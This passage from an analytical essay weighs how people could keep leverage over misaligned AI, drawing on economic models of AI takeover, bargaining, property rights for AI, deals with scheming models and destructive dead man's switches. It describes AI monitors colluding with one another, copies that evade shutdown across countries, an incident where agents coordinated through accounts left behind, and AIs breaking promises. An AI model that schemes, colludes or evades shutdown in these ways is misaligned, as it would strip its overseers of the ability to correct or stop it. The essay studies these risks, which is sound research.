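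Once people lose their leverage, they have to rely on the AI's alignment. In Mohseni's model, the minimum alignment they need is (κ/*s*) / (κ/*s* + 0.63), where κ (kappa) is the AI's output per unit of resources. With *s* at 10, the minimum is 0.94 if κ is 100 and 0.994 if κ is 1,000. The numbers depend on the units, but as the AI becomes more capable, the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI always finds more valuable uses for resources, and doesn't if the AI's wants are limited.

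### Who holds the leverage

The employee has the evidence, but only someone else can switch the system off. Her firm could use her file to threaten the system with retraining unless it works harder for the firm's shareholders. The public would gain nothing from that bargain and might never hear about it.

Mohseni makes a related point about whatever an AI depends on. If any of five countries can host its computers, it will pay only the lowest price that one of them will accept, so the countries gain leverage only by acting together. Shutting the system down also requires them to act together. If copies run in all five countries, a disclosure that persuades one government to shut down the copies it hosts leaves those in the other four running.

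Control by a small group can protect that group and leave everyone else exposed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing supply. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, these people stay better off than before AI until it can produce 92 percent of its output without people. When the AI can produce half of its output without people, the rest of the population already needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off. This difference comes from assuming that ordinary people bargain less well and lose more in a conflict, which seems plausible but is not a result of the model.

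People's leverage also depends on who monitors the AI systems. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 10 percent of their resources to people, while selfish ones keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take away 30 percent of their resources, selfish systems lose 15 percent on average, more than the 10 percent that the others give up, and they die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as more of them turn selfish. With these numbers, selfish systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population. People who rely on AI systems to monitor each other therefore need some monitors from outside that population.

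### Would a selfish AI spare people anyway?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that catastrophe is far from certain even if an AI is much stronger than people and doesn't care about them. Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, in a world where people own the zinc, and then weakens people's position step by step.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What it does |
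|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | It would lose more than it gained | Buys the zinc |
| People can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | They would take their production with them | Takes a moderate amount |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | People who lose everything produce less next year | Taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People produce only what they need to survive | Pays in advance for more |

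The second and third situations require the AI to be patient. Suppose it can either seize zinc worth 100 this year and get only 10 a year after that, or take 40 every year. It does better with the steady 40 if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can outlive people by making backups. Making an AI short-sighted so that it doesn't seek power might backfire, since it would have less reason to leave people anything.

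In the last situation, the AI trades with people only if it values later goods enough to give something up for them now. If trade would be worth 10 to it and ignoring people would be worth 8, it must value delayed goods at 80 percent or more of their immediate worth. Otherwise it ignores people, and they survive on very little.

A threat to disclose is most useful in the first situation, because people can't punish a theft they don't know about. Thompson adds that a threatened punishment is believable only if carrying it out would hurt people less than putting up with the harm. Suppose an AI system runs a country's hospitals and power grid, and switching it off would do people 200 units of harm, while its theft does them 50. People could know everything about the theft and still leave the system on. The fifth link in the chain may therefore weaken as people depend more on AI, even if officials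 keep all their legal powers.

A rival AI could act on a disclosure in place of human officials. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes the idea of setting AI systems with different goals against each other, so that each gains by betraying the others and helping people. But Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or several systems run by the same company, may bargain as a single party. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Those agents all had the same task, so this is only weak evidence about rivals with different goals.

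Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Thompson asks whether people would avoid the worst outcomes, while Mohseni asks whether they would be as well off as before AI. People living under a patient ruler that taxes away most of what they make would avoid the worst outcomes but be worse off than before. Thompson accepts that an AI in this position might resemble a slave-owner who provides food and healthcare because these raise output.

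The three situations without punishment also depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson expects the AI to keep wanting it, even if the AI is better at every job, because its time is more valuable on other work, which economists call comparative advantage. Mohseni replies that people also use resources. If they add 2 percent to the AI's output but need 10 percent of the land and energy, the AI does better without them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

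### Rights to trade and own property

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace before they become that powerful. They compare the relationship between people and an AI with different goals to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

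Suppose each side gets a payoff of 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. People want to switch off an AI that uses up resources for a purpose they don't share. The AI knows this and so has a reason to attack first, which makes people even more eager to switch it off.

In their view, threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. The same objection applies to a threat to disclose evidence. The AI might put the chance of a shutdown at 80 percent if it attacks and 75 percent if it behaves. Then *r* − *f* is only 0.05, however well the holders have hidden the evidence.

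This is a serious problem for people whose evidence shows that an AI system is already dangerous. They have good reason to release it even if the system behaves well, and staying silent in return for their own safety would leave everyone else at risk. An alarm that is raised only when the system attacks works better as a threat than a secret, because the holders have nothing to release before then and a system that behaves well is at risk only from false alarms.

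Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people could reassure an AI by promising not to switch it off. The AI would have no reason to trust the promise, and a right not to be switched off would make it safer only by making people less safe. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI might develop a cancer drug in exchange for computing time for its own goals. Courts can enforce many small contracts like this, but they couldn't enforce a treaty between people and AI after one side had destroyed the other. An attack would also end all future contracts.

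In the example, suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side gains from striking first. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, which brings 1, than by staying peaceful, which brings 0. So trade makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but it doesn't create that trust.

Property would also give an AI something to lose. Thompson mentions a deposit that an AI forfeits if it misbehaves. A court could seize one after a disclosure without shutting anything down, which would allow moderate punishment for moderate wrongdoing. However, an AI that owns a lot can buy computers, lawyers and influence, which would help it resist.

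Mohseni objects that rights to trade protect people only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

An AI that doesn't need people could make them poorer without being hostile, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. It might instead leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with unlimited wants would eventually want those resources too.

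Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to reduce the damage it does, such as pollution. It is hard to see what they could offer, because it would have to be something the AI valued and couldn't more easily take or make for itself.

### Making deals with AI systems

Some researchers want to bargain with AI systems while people are still in control. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the basic deal, in which a developer offers a system money or computing time if it admits to working against its instructions or reports other copies that have done so. An AI that could attempt a takeover but couldn't be sure of succeeding might prefer the deal. Salib, one of the researchers quoted, says of such systems, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

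These deals could produce the evidence people need. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* lists things a developer might buy from an AI, including security flaws it knows about and the signals AI systems use to collude. ("Schemers" are systems that secretly work against their developers.) An AI insider could see far more of this than the employee can.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, tested a deal with an older model, Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do and offered to give up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish did. The experiment shows that a model can respond to an offer, but not that developers know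 what to offer.

It is also unclear who the other party to a deal would be, because a promise a model makes in one conversation may not bind the thousands of other copies running at the same time. Rewarding confessions could encourage more wrongdoing, because a system might scheme just to trade evidence of its scheming for the reward. An AI that confesses also gives its developer a reason to retrain it, so the reward has to be worth more to the AI than avoiding retraining.

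The AI has to believe that people will keep their side of a deal. Researchers often test models in invented situations, so an offer might be another test. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, generalizes this objection, arguing that for any honest way of making deals, there is a deceptive one that looks the same to the AI. If the AI thought there was a 50 percent chance its developer was honest before an offer, it should still think so afterwards, because a dishonest developer would have made the same offer.

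An honest developer can respond by doing things that are hard to fake. It could keep its word for years, or mark genuine offers with a special tag that it never uses in a test. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that past honesty may not count for much if the relationship is likely to end soon after the stakes become large. A developer that has honoured fifty deals worth $1,000 each might still break one worth $1 billion. The same objection applies to the employee's promise of silence.

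Yudkowsky and Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, consider a young AI that offers people a large part of the universe's resources if they let it become superintelligent. They argue that it would break this promise. People often keep their word because evolution gave them a sense of honour, and there is no good reason to expect AI training to produce the same one. Once the AI is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

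A sincere promise from the AI may not help either, because the later system could differ greatly from the one that made it. Most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at four. The AI might offer tools for checking its honesty, but people would have to know the tools worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people bargaining with a far more capable AI to somebody buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A clever dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out a broken one, so the buyer can't estimate that chance from the share of working cars in the market.

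Promises between AI systems could be more reliable than promises between an AI and people. Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues studied simple programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. People can't read an AI in this way. Superintelligent systems might therefore be able to make firm agreements that exclude people, which is another reason not to count on rivalry between them.

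These objections are strongest against deals in which the AI gets power now and does its part later. They are much weaker if both sides do their part while the AI is still under control. For example, if the AI hands over a list of security flaws, the developer can test each one before giving it anything in return. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly distinguishes things people can check soon, such as whether an AI has stopped underperforming on easily checked tasks, from promises they can't check. According to the same post, the gains from trade probably won't be large. Small deals still seem worth trying because they could supply evidence at little risk, but they don't replace the ability to switch the system off.

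### Switches that cause destruction

People who expect officials to fail have suggested a much more violent dead man's switch. In one version, randomly chosen people would receive implants before any superintelligence existed. If they died in a way that is rare in normal life but likely in an AI attack, the implants would set off nuclear bombs or devices that wreck electronics. The AI would then keep people alive and happy because the explosions would be worse for it.

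Such a switch works even if no audience believes anything and no official acts, so only the first three of the five links have to hold. If each link holds 90 percent of the time, *r* is 0.73 instead of the 0.59 for all five.

But a false release would be a catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 implants, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of going off by mistake. The chance of at least one going off is about 0.1 percent a year, or 5 percent over 50 years. If the explosions would kill 100 million people, the switch would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year before any AI has attacked anyone. A terrorist group could also set it off by killing people who carry the implants.

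The threat also fails Thompson's test of credibility, because carrying it out would hurt people more than almost anything it could punish. An automatic switch makes the threat credible by removing the choice, but then nobody can stop the switch from triggering by mistake.

The switch would not keep people happy either. It reacts to deaths, so an AI could lock the people with implants in a guarded hospital and do as it liked with everyone else, much as the United States could prosecute Assange without killing anybody. It could also try to disable the implants, or attack while surgeons were still fitting them. If the explosions went off, people would lose their cities, but an AI with data centres underground or in remote places might lose only a small part of its output.

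Disclosure leaves the decision about a shutdown to people who can examine the evidence first. Officials who learned that an AI system was attacking would usually want to shut it down anyway, which makes the threat closer to what Schelling called a warning. They may be slow, frightened or dependent on the system, and a persuasive opponent can exploit all of these weaknesses. But if they shut down a harmless system by mistake, they can switch it back on the following week.
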